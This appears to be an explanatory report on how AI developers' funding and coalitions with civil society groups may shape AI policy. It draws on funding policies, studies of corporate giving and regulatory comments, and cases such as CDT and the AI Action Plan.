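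An East Bay man said he scrapped his ballot measures "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which summarises his interview with Politico. OpenAI had looked into his background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother had also invested with an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI asked the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance rules, to investigate his connections.

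Oldham said that he and his stepsister hadn't been close for 20 years, that her job was a coincidence, and that he had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to what it called a personal attack on its employee.

OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. An unknown person had proposed rules for its industry, had a relative at a competitor, and had filed on the same day as someone who had written another initiative aimed at AI companies. Asking a regulator to check who is behind a ballot measure is also a normal use of campaign finance law. SFist describes the complaint and OpenAI's inquiries but no specific threat, so the charge of intimidation rests mainly on Oldham's account of how the pressure felt.

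Even if he hadn't withdrawn, his proposal probably wouldn't have become law. Collecting enough signatures typically costs millions of dollars, and he told Politico that he had only wanted to raise awareness. The episode matters more as a warning to other people without lawyers or an organisation behind them. An established group would have expected questions about its funding and had answers ready.

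### How groups protect themselves

The simplest protection is to refuse company money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, has taken none since mid-2022. It relies on foundations, which generally fund its broad goals rather than particular projects. METR also refuses payments from AI companies, and it won't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than most policies, and it guards against wealthy employees who might promote their company's interests as strongly as the company would.

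Refusing money from AI developers makes it harder for METR to hire. It needs researchers who understand the newest models, and many of them could work for the developers instead. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR must therefore compete with these companies for staff. METR also accepts large amounts of free model use from them, so refusing their money has reduced its dependence on them but not ended it.

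Other groups accept company money but limit it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, caps total corporate donations at 30% of its yearly budget and any single donation at 7.5% of the previous year's income, according to its *Fundraising Policy*. Under these limits, a group with a budget and income of €2 million could accept €150,000 from one company and €600,000 from all companies combined. It could then lose any one corporate donor without closing. The Austrian group epicenter.works sets the same percentages in its own *Fundraising Policy*.

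These caps work less well if several donors want the same thing. Four AI developers could each give 7.5% and all object to the same campaign. EDRi's board can also approve exceptions, and the policy doesn't mention free use of AI models, which could become as hard to give up as money. The main corporate donors listed on EDRi's *Funding* page for 2025 include Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and several privacy software companies, but none of the large frontier developers.

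Disclosure lets outsiders judge the relationship. Data & Society, a research institute that began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, lists every donor of more than $10,000 and refuses anonymous gifts. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) adds that Microsoft's funding ended in 2017 but that the institute's founder still worked for Microsoft's research division, a connection that a list of grants would not have shown. Few groups publish the agreements themselves, although the American Federation of Teachers published its privacy contract with Microsoft.

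Public donor lists would have answered one of OpenAI's questions without a subpoena, but they can also expose supporters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation keeps as little information about its donors as it can, because its opponents have tried to get donor records to intimidate people. One compromise is to name companies and large donors but not individuals who give small amounts.

EFF also generally sells donated shares within three business days of its first reasonable chance to do so on a public exchange, so that it has no stake in a company whose products it may criticise. A group given shares in a private AI company, though, might have to hold them for years. EFF's programme staff don't raise money for their own projects or salaries, which makes it easier for them to criticise a donor.

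A group can also put its right to criticise in writing. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian organisation, rejects any funding condition meant to influence its policy positions or public statements. Groups without their own policy can adapt Liberties' *Model Ethical Funding Policy to Help Civil Society Organisations*. Such a rule stops a company from buying silence through a contract, but staff may still hold back because they hope the company will renew its grant. A group can reduce that temptation by asking for several years' funding in advance, or by keeping enough money in reserve to leave a partnership, as Access Now left the Partnership on AI.

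## Does company money change what funded organisations say?

Groups that cap or refuse company money do so because they think it could change what they say. The best evidence on whether it does comes from older industries, such as banking, electricity and soft drinks, where researchers can compare many years of gifts with what the recipients said afterwards. Much of the money from AI developers is too recent for a comparison on that scale.

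### Gifts and comments on federal rules

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, the public can comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before finalising the rule. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these comments to test whether a company's donations to non-profits are linked to what those non-profits tell regulators.

The economists started with companies that had appeared on lists of the largest US firms between 1995 and 2016. Many of these companies give through a charitable foundation, which has to name its recipients in a public tax return. The economists matched these recipients, by name and location, with organisations that had commented on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. This gave them 892 companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had each commented at least once. For every pair of company and non-profit, they could see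 when the company's foundation gave the non-profit money and when both commented on the same rule.

In a given year, the average company and organisation had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company had given the organisation money that year or the year before, the chance was 76% higher, or about 0.31%. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so it doesn't just reflect lasting shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a medical charity. When the economists also allowed for how active each organisation was each year, the increase fell to 46%. Gifts made the year after a comment showed no such link, so companies don't seem to have been rewarding organisations for comments they had already made.

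The comments also became slightly more alike. The economists used software that scores how similar two texts are by the words they share, giving more weight to unusual words. A company's comment was 4.7% of a standard deviation closer to a recent recipient's than to those of other non-profits writing about the same rule. Scaled like IQ scores, the difference would be less than one point. Comparing each pair with itself over time gave a larger estimate, 6.1%, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant by the usual test.

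Two comments can use similar words to make opposite arguments, so the economists also compared how negative the comments were. Recipients were neither more nor less likely than other non-profits to match the donor's tone. The text analysis is therefore better evidence that donors and recipients raise similar subjects after a gift than that they agree more.

Finally, Bertrand and colleagues looked at the discussion of comments that an agency publishes with its final rule. The discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a group the company had recently funded had also commented. Among agencies that usually name commenters, it also cited the company 33% more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the results. The economists showed that these companies got more of the regulator's attention, but not that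 they got the rules they wanted. An agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it, and the economists did not compare the comments with the legal text of the rules.

The link between gifts and joint commenting was stronger for rules that attracted many comments, and in industries dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is. However, research and policy organisations, which developers often fund on AI policy, seemed to respond less to gifts than other non-profits did, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

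### Three explanations

In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for low-income and minority families. The next year both organisations commented on a proposed mortgage rule, warning that strict down-payment requirements would stop people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues use the case as an illustration and don't accuse either side of deception.

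The public record fits three explanations. The gift may have changed what Greenlining was willing to say. The bank may have chosen Greenlining because Greenlining already wanted easier credit, which is selection. Or Greenlining may have already held the same view but lacked the staff time to write a comment until the grant paid for it, which is amplification.

Selection alone can't easily explain the wider results. If a company funded a group only because the two had always agreed, its gifts would not need to come just before both commented on the same rule. The economists accept that selection could still explain the timing if companies look for new allies whenever a rule comes up, but point out that this would take very precise targeting.

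Amplification fits the increase in joint comments well. It can also mislead a regulator even if every comment is sincere. As a hypothetical example, suppose four consumer groups agree with a company about a rule and six disagree. Only half of each side can afford to comment, so the regulator receives two comments in favour and three against. If the company pays for all four groups that agree with it to comment, the regulator receives four in favour and three against, and may conclude that consumer groups support the company. A regulator that knew about the grants could take them into account.

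A change of position is easiest to see in individual cases. Bertrand and colleagues describe how Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several parts of the US, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and stopped the campaign in 2010. The timing is suspicious, though a charity can drop a campaign for other reasons.

The influence of company money is much clearer in the case of the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, which received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014, while the company was asking the state to weaken its energy efficiency goals, the branch filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The state commission cited those comments when it cut the goals by 90%. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the company's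 position if it wanted the money. After the NAACP's St. Louis branch criticised fossil fuels to the federal environmental regulator, the coal company Peabody stopped funding the branch, reportedly explaining that it only gave money to its friends.

These cases show that companies sometimes buy support and punish criticism, but not how often. Journalists and courts investigate the relationships that look worst, while a charity that takes a grant and carries on as before rarely gets attention. The large statistical study doesn't have this problem, but it can't show what happened in any one relationship. Together, the cases and the study suggest that amplification is common and that funded organisations sometimes change their positions, though probably less often.

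### How much corporate giving is political?

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by most of the same economists, studied companies' motives instead of recipients' statements. The economists linked each company to members of Congress through the subjects it lobbied on and the committees that handled them. A legislator who joined the committee that oversees banks, for example, became more important to companies lobbying on banking. The economists checked whether those companies' foundations gave more to charities in the legislator's district.

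Corporate foundations' gifts to a congressional district fell for a time after its legislator left Congress, and direct campaign contributions followed the same pattern. A non-profit with a politician on its board was also more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a corporate foundation as a similar non-profit without one.

To estimate how much of this giving was political, the economists compared it with contributions from companies' political action committees, which they assumed were entirely political. When the number of subjects connecting a company to a legislator rose by 10%, the company's campaign contributions rose by about 6.4% and its charitable gifts to the district by 0.4%. Charity responded about one-sixteenth as strongly, so about 6.3% of it was probably political. US companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political share would be about $1.13 billion,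 or 2.5 times what their political action committees gave candidates.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of charity and campaign money to the company by the same proportion. If it raises the value of campaign money twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6%. Other versions of the calculation put that share as high as 15.9%, which would still leave most corporate giving without a detectable political motive.

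These gifts work differently from those in the study of federal rules, because a gift to a housing charity in a legislator's district can please the legislator even if the charity says nothing about regulation. The paper therefore supports the suspicion that some companies give to gain influence, but it is not evidence that recipients change their views.

### Technology money in universities

Governments often ask academics for advice on AI because they expect them to be independent of the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined how many have taken industry money. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

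There was enough information to classify 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received such funding. Among the 33 who had also published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received it. When the study also counted company funding for a professor's PhD and any past work for one of the companies, 32 of the 33 had a connection.

The real shares are uncertain because many professors don't publish their funding. Another 16 AI ethics researchers could not be classified, so the share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%. The four universities are also among the richest and best known, and companies may fund researchers elsewhere much less.

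The study's figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers. Among all AI professors with known funding, the share who had received company money was also 58% (48 of 83). Companies may have been funding AI research in general, and some of the people they funded also wrote about ethics.

More importantly, Abdalla and Abdalla counted financial ties but did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers wrote. One could compare the 19 who had direct funding with the 14 who did not, although the groups are small. A comparison would be nearly impossible under the broader definition, because only one researcher had no connection.

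Academics who read early versions of "The Grey Hoodie Project" objected that peer review, in which other experts check a paper before publication, already protects research from company influence. The paper answers that medicine also has peer review, and tobacco money distorted health research anyway. This is a good reply, because reviewers can find mistakes in a paper but can't see which questions the researchers avoided. Tobacco is still an imperfect comparison, as the paper acknowledges. Technology companies' products have clearer benefits, and litigation exposed the tobacco industry's reasons for funding research but hasn't exposed theirs.

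The industry's critics can also face suspicion about their funding. Google questioned research by Campaign for Accountability, the watchdog that investigated Google's ties to Engine, pointing out that Oracle, a Google competitor, funded the group. Funding from either Oracle or Google is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the evidence false.

### What AI policy groups disclose

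Several of the best-known organisations working on AI policy publish lists of their donors. The *Funding Policy* of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists donors by the size of their gifts. These donors include Google Research, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. CSET says its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas. *Our Donors*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names everyone who gave at least $5,000 in its 2025 financial year and lists companies and trade associations separately.

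Lists like these show that a tie exists, but they usually don't explain what the money was for or when it runs out. Charitable foundations often publish more. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page records two grants to that digital rights group, one of $750,000 over 36 months from 2023 and one of $1.2 million over 38 months from 2025. The newer grant is worth about $380,000 a year. Both are for general support, which means the group may spend the money as it likes. Developers could easily publish the same details about their own policy grants.

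Some groups have less to disclose. The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law lists foundations, individual donors and legal settlement awards as its funding sources on its *Support* page. Those awards can come from technology companies that settled privacy lawsuits, but a company has little power over a group it pays only once and under a court's supervision.

### A test case

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a useful case for testing whether recipients will oppose their donors. It campaigns on privacy, free expression and civil rights online, and has long accepted money from foundations and large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft.

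In September 2026 CDT and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, organised a letter to President Trump about the government's new framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework was voluntary for companies, and the White House had not published it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the framework's details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

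Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had 28 signatories, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. They wanted the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that it might need to keep some parts of the framework secret for security reasons. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

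CDT was therefore objecting to an arrangement that could benefit some of its donors. But the letter is weak evidence of independence, because its demands were directed at the White House and not at any of the companies. There is no public evidence that any developer opposed publication, and some may have welcomed it. CDT also signed alongside 27 other organisations, so a donor annoyed by the letter would have had little reason to blame CDT in particular.

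The Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT's) position on federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test, because developers would gain a great deal from preemption. In December 2025 CDT repeated in its newsletter a comment by staff member Travis Hall that Congress had rejected preemption and "should continue to reject" it. Six months later OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of several state laws and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

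The best test is the dispute over the EU's Code of Practice. Google and Microsoft, two of CDT's donors, had specifically asked for discrimination to be made an optional risk, and CDT published the joint letter opposing that change.

These examples show that company money has not stopped CDT from opposing its donors, but they don't rule out other effects. CDT might have campaigned harder without the money, or on different subjects. A company hoping for an unlikely ally might even prefer to fund a group that often disagrees with it.

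Researchers could check whether CDT avoids certain subjects by comparing the subjects it works on with those of similar groups that take no company money, such as the AI Now Institute. If CDT regularly avoided an issue that the other groups considered important and its donors considered threatening, this would be more worrying than any single statement in the donors' favour.

Researchers could also repeat the study of federal rules with AI organisations. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its plan for AI, and Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CDT and CSET among those that responded. One consultation can't show how a group's comments change after a gift, but there will be more. The researchers would need the date of each gift, which most donor lists don't give.

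### What the law makes public

| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Clients, payments, broad subjects and the institutions lobbied | What the lobbyists asked for; grants to outside groups |
| US charity tax returns | Grants made by a company's foundation | The names of a public charity's donors; gifts made directly by a company |
| California ballot committee reports | Contributions to the campaign and the largest donors | What the donor's allies receive outside the campaign |
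| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying costs in broad bands; a non-profit's largest funders | Smaller gifts; what the money was for |

Lobbying reports are a good measure of how much the industry itself lobbies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* used them to count the lobbyists working on AI for each client in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying that year at a record $130 million. But the Chamber's reports don't show which members' dues paid for its lobbyists.

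The law requires more disclosure of gifts to non-profits when they pass through a foundation than when a company gives directly. Bertrand and colleagues could study only foundation grants, because they could not trace companies' direct gifts or executives' personal ones. If companies give directly when they most want to avoid attention, the study missed the gifts that matter most. The same gap exists for AI companies. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation should appear in the foundation's tax return, but a grant from OpenAI itself may not appear anywhere.

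Tax returns also arrive late. A foundation that uses the calendar year and takes the usual extension can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027. A legislator who received a friendly letter from one of its grantees in February 2026 would vote on the bill long before the grant became public.

California's rules for ballot committees are stricter and require faster reporting, but the reports help only people who think to look them up. The child safety groups that OpenAI's coalition emailed had little reason to do so.

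In Brussels, organisations that want to meet senior officials generally have to join the Transparency Register. Companies estimate their annual lobbying costs in the register, while non-profits and think tanks publish their total budget and name only contributors that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. Large organisations can therefore take substantial sums from companies without naming them in the register. For example, a €30,000 corporate membership of the Centre for European Policy Studies would exceed 10% of the think tank's budget only if that budget were below €300,000. European Digital Rights caps corporate gifts at a level that keeps most of them below the threshold.

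All these rules put the information in a database, but the people who need it are reading a letter or a comment. Agencies and legislatures could instead ask every organisation that comments on a proposal to name any recent donor with a direct interest in it. A think tank with a few corporate donors could do this in one sentence. Officials could then discount support that a company had amplified, but they would not learn which groups took a company's money and decided not to comment.

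## Do coalitions change laws and rules?

Even if every organisation named its donors, officials would not know whether a partnership between a developer and an outside group had changed a law. Finding out would require knowing what legislators would have done without the partnership, which nobody can observe. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar notes that most advocacy happens in partnerships, yet there is little evidence on whether working in coalitions brings success. Dwidar spent seven years collecting evidence on more than 1,700 coalitions.

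### Why influence is hard to measure

Bills with a coalition behind them may pass more often than other bills even if the coalitions have no effect, because companies and advocacy groups choose which bills to support and have good reasons to choose likely winners. Supporting such a bill takes little effort, and the supporter can claim some of the credit. OpenAI endorsed California's SB 813, a bill about organisations that assess AI models, on the day the governor signed it. In a dataset that recorded only final positions, this would appear as a win for a developer and an advocacy group on the same side.

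Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature considers 100 AI bills. The 50 popular bills each have an 80% chance of passing, and the 50 unpopular ones each have a 20% chance. A developer and its civil society partners back 50 of the bills, 40 of them popular. Their support doesn't change any bill's chances.

| Invented bills | Backed by the coalition | Not backed |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 32 of 40 pass | 8 of 10 pass |
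| Unpopular | 2 of 10 pass | 8 of 40 pass |
| All | 34 of 50 pass (68%) | 16 of 50 pass (32%) |

The coalition's bills pass more than twice as often as the rest, even though the coalition has no influence. The difference comes entirely from which bills it selected, so this is a selection problem. A researcher could avoid wrongly crediting the coalition by comparing popular bills only with other popular bills, which pass 80% of the time with or without the coalition. But that requires a measure of each bill's popularity from before the coalition joined. The number of legislators who have signed on by the final vote wouldn't work, because the coalition may have recruited some of them.

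Legislators may also use coalitions to predict which bills can pass. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* argues that a coalition of diverse interests gives committee leaders an early sign that a bill can survive the whole legislative process, which helps them decide which bills deserve their committee's time. If this is right, coalitions do help bills advance. But the sign is only reliable if diverse coalitions tend to form around bills that can pass, and that tendency makes it hard to measure how much influence the coalitions have.

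Selection can hide influence as well as exaggerate it. A group may save its most expensive campaigns for bills in trouble, and its opponents may campaign harder in response. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing. A coalition's campaign would raise this to 70%, but trade associations respond with their own campaign and bring the chance back down to 50%. A researcher would see no effect, even though the chance would have fallen to 30% if the associations had campaigned unopposed. Judge-Lord similarly warns in *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure on federal agencies, that groups may decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win.

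Successful opposition is even harder to detect. If a developer's partner persuades a senator not to introduce a bill, there is no text to compare, no vote to count and often no public record that anyone considered the idea. Most bills fail, so a company can also claim credit for defeating one that would have failed anyway.

### What political scientists have found

Defenders of the status quo have a large advantage. *Lobbying and policy change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) examined 98 issues in US national politics and found that 60% of recent lobbying campaigns had failed to change policy, despite millions of dollars in spending. A developer that wants to stop a new law therefore starts with better odds than the advocacy groups that want to pass it, and counting its victories would overstate how persuasive it is. On federal preemption, the industry's opponents have the advantage, because the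 industry needs Congress to act.

Advocacy groups have much more success with bills they bring to the legislature themselves. California's official records can list an outside organisation as a bill's sponsor if it wrote the bill and found a legislator to introduce it. Kroeger used these records to study bills from 1993 to 2014 and found that those with outside sponsors made up 40% of bills introduced but more than 60% of those that became law, which implies they succeeded at more than twice the rate of other bills.

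The link remained when Kroeger matched sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones. Matching is much better than the raw comparison in the invented example, but it can only use recorded information, so a group that privately knew the committee chair liked its idea would still look more influential than it was. Sponsoring a bill also takes far more work than endorsing one, so Kroeger's results are better evidence about the influence of the groups that sponsored SB 53, the frontier AI law, than about that of Anthropic, which endorsed it late in the legislative process.

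Federal rules are easier to study than laws because agencies usually publish a proposed text, the public's comments and a final text. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influence these rules when their members agree on a position and some can supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, looked at a later stage, when the president's budget office reviews agencies' rules. They analysed more than 1,500 rules with a statistical model that accounts for selection, and found a link between lobbying and changes during the review.

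The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes how researchers measured those changes by running the texts from before and after the review through plagiarism-detection software. This gives an objective measure of how much a rule changed, but it can't show on its own that the lobbyists wanted the change, since an official might rewrite a paragraph for other reasons in the same week as a meeting.

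The research on diverse coalitions, which bring together different kinds of interest groups, is the most relevant to developers' partnerships. Junk studied 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more likely than more uniform ones to get what they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but did worse on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that members of a diverse coalition have a stronger reason to overcome their disagreements when they face more competition.

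*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) analysed comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by US agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with many types of organisation, but not from those that were merely bipartisan or dominated by businesses. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence.

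Unlike Junk, Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence on less prominent rules. Both results may be right, because they concern different decision-makers. An elected politician has most to gain from broad support when the public is paying attention. An agency official who receives few comments on an obscure rule may give more weight to a good comment from an unusual group of organisations. Neither study tested this explanation.

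If it is correct, a developer and a children's charity should help each other most in a legislature when the issue is already prominent, as chatbot safety was in California in 2026. On a technical standard that few people follow, they might have more influence on an agency than on legislators. Dwidar's result on business-dominated coalitions also suggests that adding one charity to a letter from nine technology companies would not help much.

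An outside group may gain more from its partner's power than from the partnership itself. In *Power to the partner*, an earlier dissertation on more than 12,000 organisations, Dwidar found that advocates for minorities did not gain significantly more influence over federal rules just by lobbying in coalitions, but did when those coalitions included more elite partners. Judge-Lord adds that coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, but that legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. A civil society group could therefore have a practical reason to join a well-connected developer even if it doesn't want the developer's money.

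*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviews 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023, most of them about the US or the EU. It finds that a group's decision to join a coalition depends mainly on shared ideology and on features of the issue, such as its prominence. Because prominence affects both who forms a coalition and who wins, researchers who ignore it could mistake the effect of public attention for the effect of the coalition. Some studies also count any organisations that take the same side as a coalition, while others require them to coordinate, and only coordination resembles a partnership.

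### What experts and news reports can show about AI

Research on AI policy mostly concerns company influence in general. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society organisations. They chose not to contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models.

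In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and "academic capture", in which companies influence scholars who then influence policy, came up in 10. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict ones that shut out competitors.

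These counts show which channels experts considered important, not how much any channel changed a law. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 53 and before the AI industry had its own super PACs.

Whether a policy counts as capture also depends on what is in the public interest. The interviewees suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, so two researchers could agree on what a company did and what law resulted but disagree on whether it was capture.

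*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for regulatory capture in news coverage of major AI events around the world. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence and compares them with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that companies use a tactic, but not how often it works. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) has a similar limit, because it examines how the industry framed the issues in six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, not which laws followed.

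### Who gives regulators evidence?

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match, and found that businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of commenter except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine.

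Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and relied much more on laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. Civil society groups could play a similar part in a partnership. The successful coalitions in Nelson and Yackee's study combined agreement with technical information. A developer whose comments cite few sources might find a partner's research useful.

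But agencies often cite a comment without making any related change to a rule's binding text. This was true of about two-thirds of citations in Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which Tran and colleagues cite. Love argues that agencies discuss comments, including those from wealthy groups that they go on to reject, partly to protect themselves in court. This makes it harder to interpret Bertrand and colleagues' finding that agencies paid more attention to a company's comment when a non-profit it had funded also commented.

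Companies can also influence an agency outside public comments, by presenting their best evidence in a private meeting or persuading Congress to stop the agency from acting. Tran and colleagues acknowledge these other routes and conclude only that the comments give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through better information.

### The AI Action Plan

The best known comparison between company requests and a final text concerns the White House's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. The administration had asked for public comments in February and received 10,068. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified them before the plan appeared. The technology industry broadly wanted light regulation and American leadership, though its members disagreed on much else. Civil society groups put more emphasis on trust,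 accountability and reducing risks. The paper is a useful record of what each side wanted, but it does not show whose requests the plan adopted.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, compared the plan with the submissions of seven large technology companies. Some matches are specific. Meta recommended a new nationwide permit for data centres and a faster permitting process under the Clean Water Act, and both appeared in the plan. OpenAI asked for certain projects to be exempt from environmental reviews, and the plan proposed such exemptions.

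Dinesh argues that these similarities can't be coincidences because the law requires agencies to consider relevant comments, but that requirement applies to binding rules, and the plan was only advisory. The specific wording is better evidence, although the White House could have taken the same ideas from a data centre company, an earlier bill or its own staff.

The case that Meta influenced the plan's support for open models is weaker. Dinesh thinks it probably did, because Meta was the only one of the seven companies to ask the government to prioritise open models. But the AI Alliance, which exists to promote open AI, also submitted a comment, and with more than 10,000 comments, almost any proposal in the plan will match somebody's request.

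Different organisations can also claim credit for the same sentence in a policy. Dinesh links the plan's support for better methods of testing AI models to requests from Amazon and Anthropic. *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, by Nicholas Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, treats the testing provisions as evidence that experts' comments reached the White House, but otherwise calls the plan a handout to powerful technology companies. Both explanations could be right, or officials may have wanted better tests before they read any comments.

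The same problem arises with the plan's position on chip exports. Google, OpenAI and Meta had asked for looser controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement, which Dinesh presents as a limit on industry influence. Anthropic supports export controls, so by the same method, this could count as Anthropic's victory over the other three. A simpler explanation is that the administration had its own views on national security.

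IAPP's *AI in every home* made a broader comparison, using comments from 755 organisations. The plan reflected common requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business, but left out copyright, privacy legislation and safeguards for high-risk uses, which many organisations had also wanted. It also prioritised subjects that few had raised, such as "woke AI". The administration seems to have accepted requests that fitted its agenda and ignored many others. This would produce many matches with company submissions even if those submissions had not changed anyone's mind.

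### Following a bill through its amendments

Successive drafts of a law provide better evidence of a coalition's influence than the final text alone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces a state bill that required companies to disclose information about AI training data. Opponents complained about vague definitions and trade secrets. Committee amendments then narrowed the definition of AI and replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary".

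The opponents raised further objections, and each round of amendments again moved the bill closer to their position. The Senate version added exceptions, including one for AI that helps operate aircraft, and let companies give general ranges instead of exact figures. Another group of organisations criticised the bill's broad scope, and later amendments limited it to generative AI and to a system's original developer.

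This is fairly strong evidence that lobbying weakened the bill, because the objections came first and the amendments repeatedly addressed them. It isn't conclusive, since committee staff may have noticed the same drafting problems independently. Some changes may also have improved the bill. The companies lobbied against the bill without a civil society partner, so the case can't show whether they would have achieved more or less with one.

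| Study | What it measures | Relevance to partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts' opinions on how companies influence policy | Some, because it covers influence through academics and think tanks |
| Birhane and colleagues | Tactics that appear in news articles | Indirect; covers company influence in general |
| *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* | How the industry framed AI in Senate hearings | Indirect; concerns arguments, not alliances |
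| Tran and colleagues | Sources cited in public comments | Indirect; compares types of commenter, not partners |
| Carvão and colleagues | Positions before the AI Action Plan | A baseline for later comparisons |
| Dinesh | Similarity between company requests and the plan | None directly; concerns lobbying |
| IAPP | Which common requests the plan reflected or left out | None directly; covers organisations separately |
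| *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* | Objections and later amendments to one bill | None directly; concerns lobbying |

### What better evidence would need

Researchers could test partnerships better by tracking each change a developer asked for, rather than whether a whole bill passed. For every request, including those that failed, they would record the date, whether a partner supported it and whether the change appeared in a later draft. Software could find copied wording, as in Haeder and Yackee's study, but people would still need to read the drafts because text matching would miss deletions, such as the removal of a right to sue.

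Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers request 100 changes across 20 bills, 60 alone and 40 with a civil society partner. Legislators adopt 15 of the solo requests (25%) and 18 of the joint ones (45%). Partners seem to raise the adoption rate by 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that for half of the 40 joint requests, the partner had publicly asked for the same change before working with the developer. Legislators adopt 12 of these 20 requests (60%) but only six of the other 20 (30%), which is barely above the rate for requests developers made alone. Most of the apparent benefit would then come from developers joining demands that already had support. A researcher would need to know the partners' earlier positions to see this.

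Researchers could collect partners' past positions from letters, testimony and committee records. California's committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, so researchers could also see who changed sides between drafts, as they can for SB 1119, the chatbot law. Funding dates would show whether a partner changed its position before or after receiving a grant.

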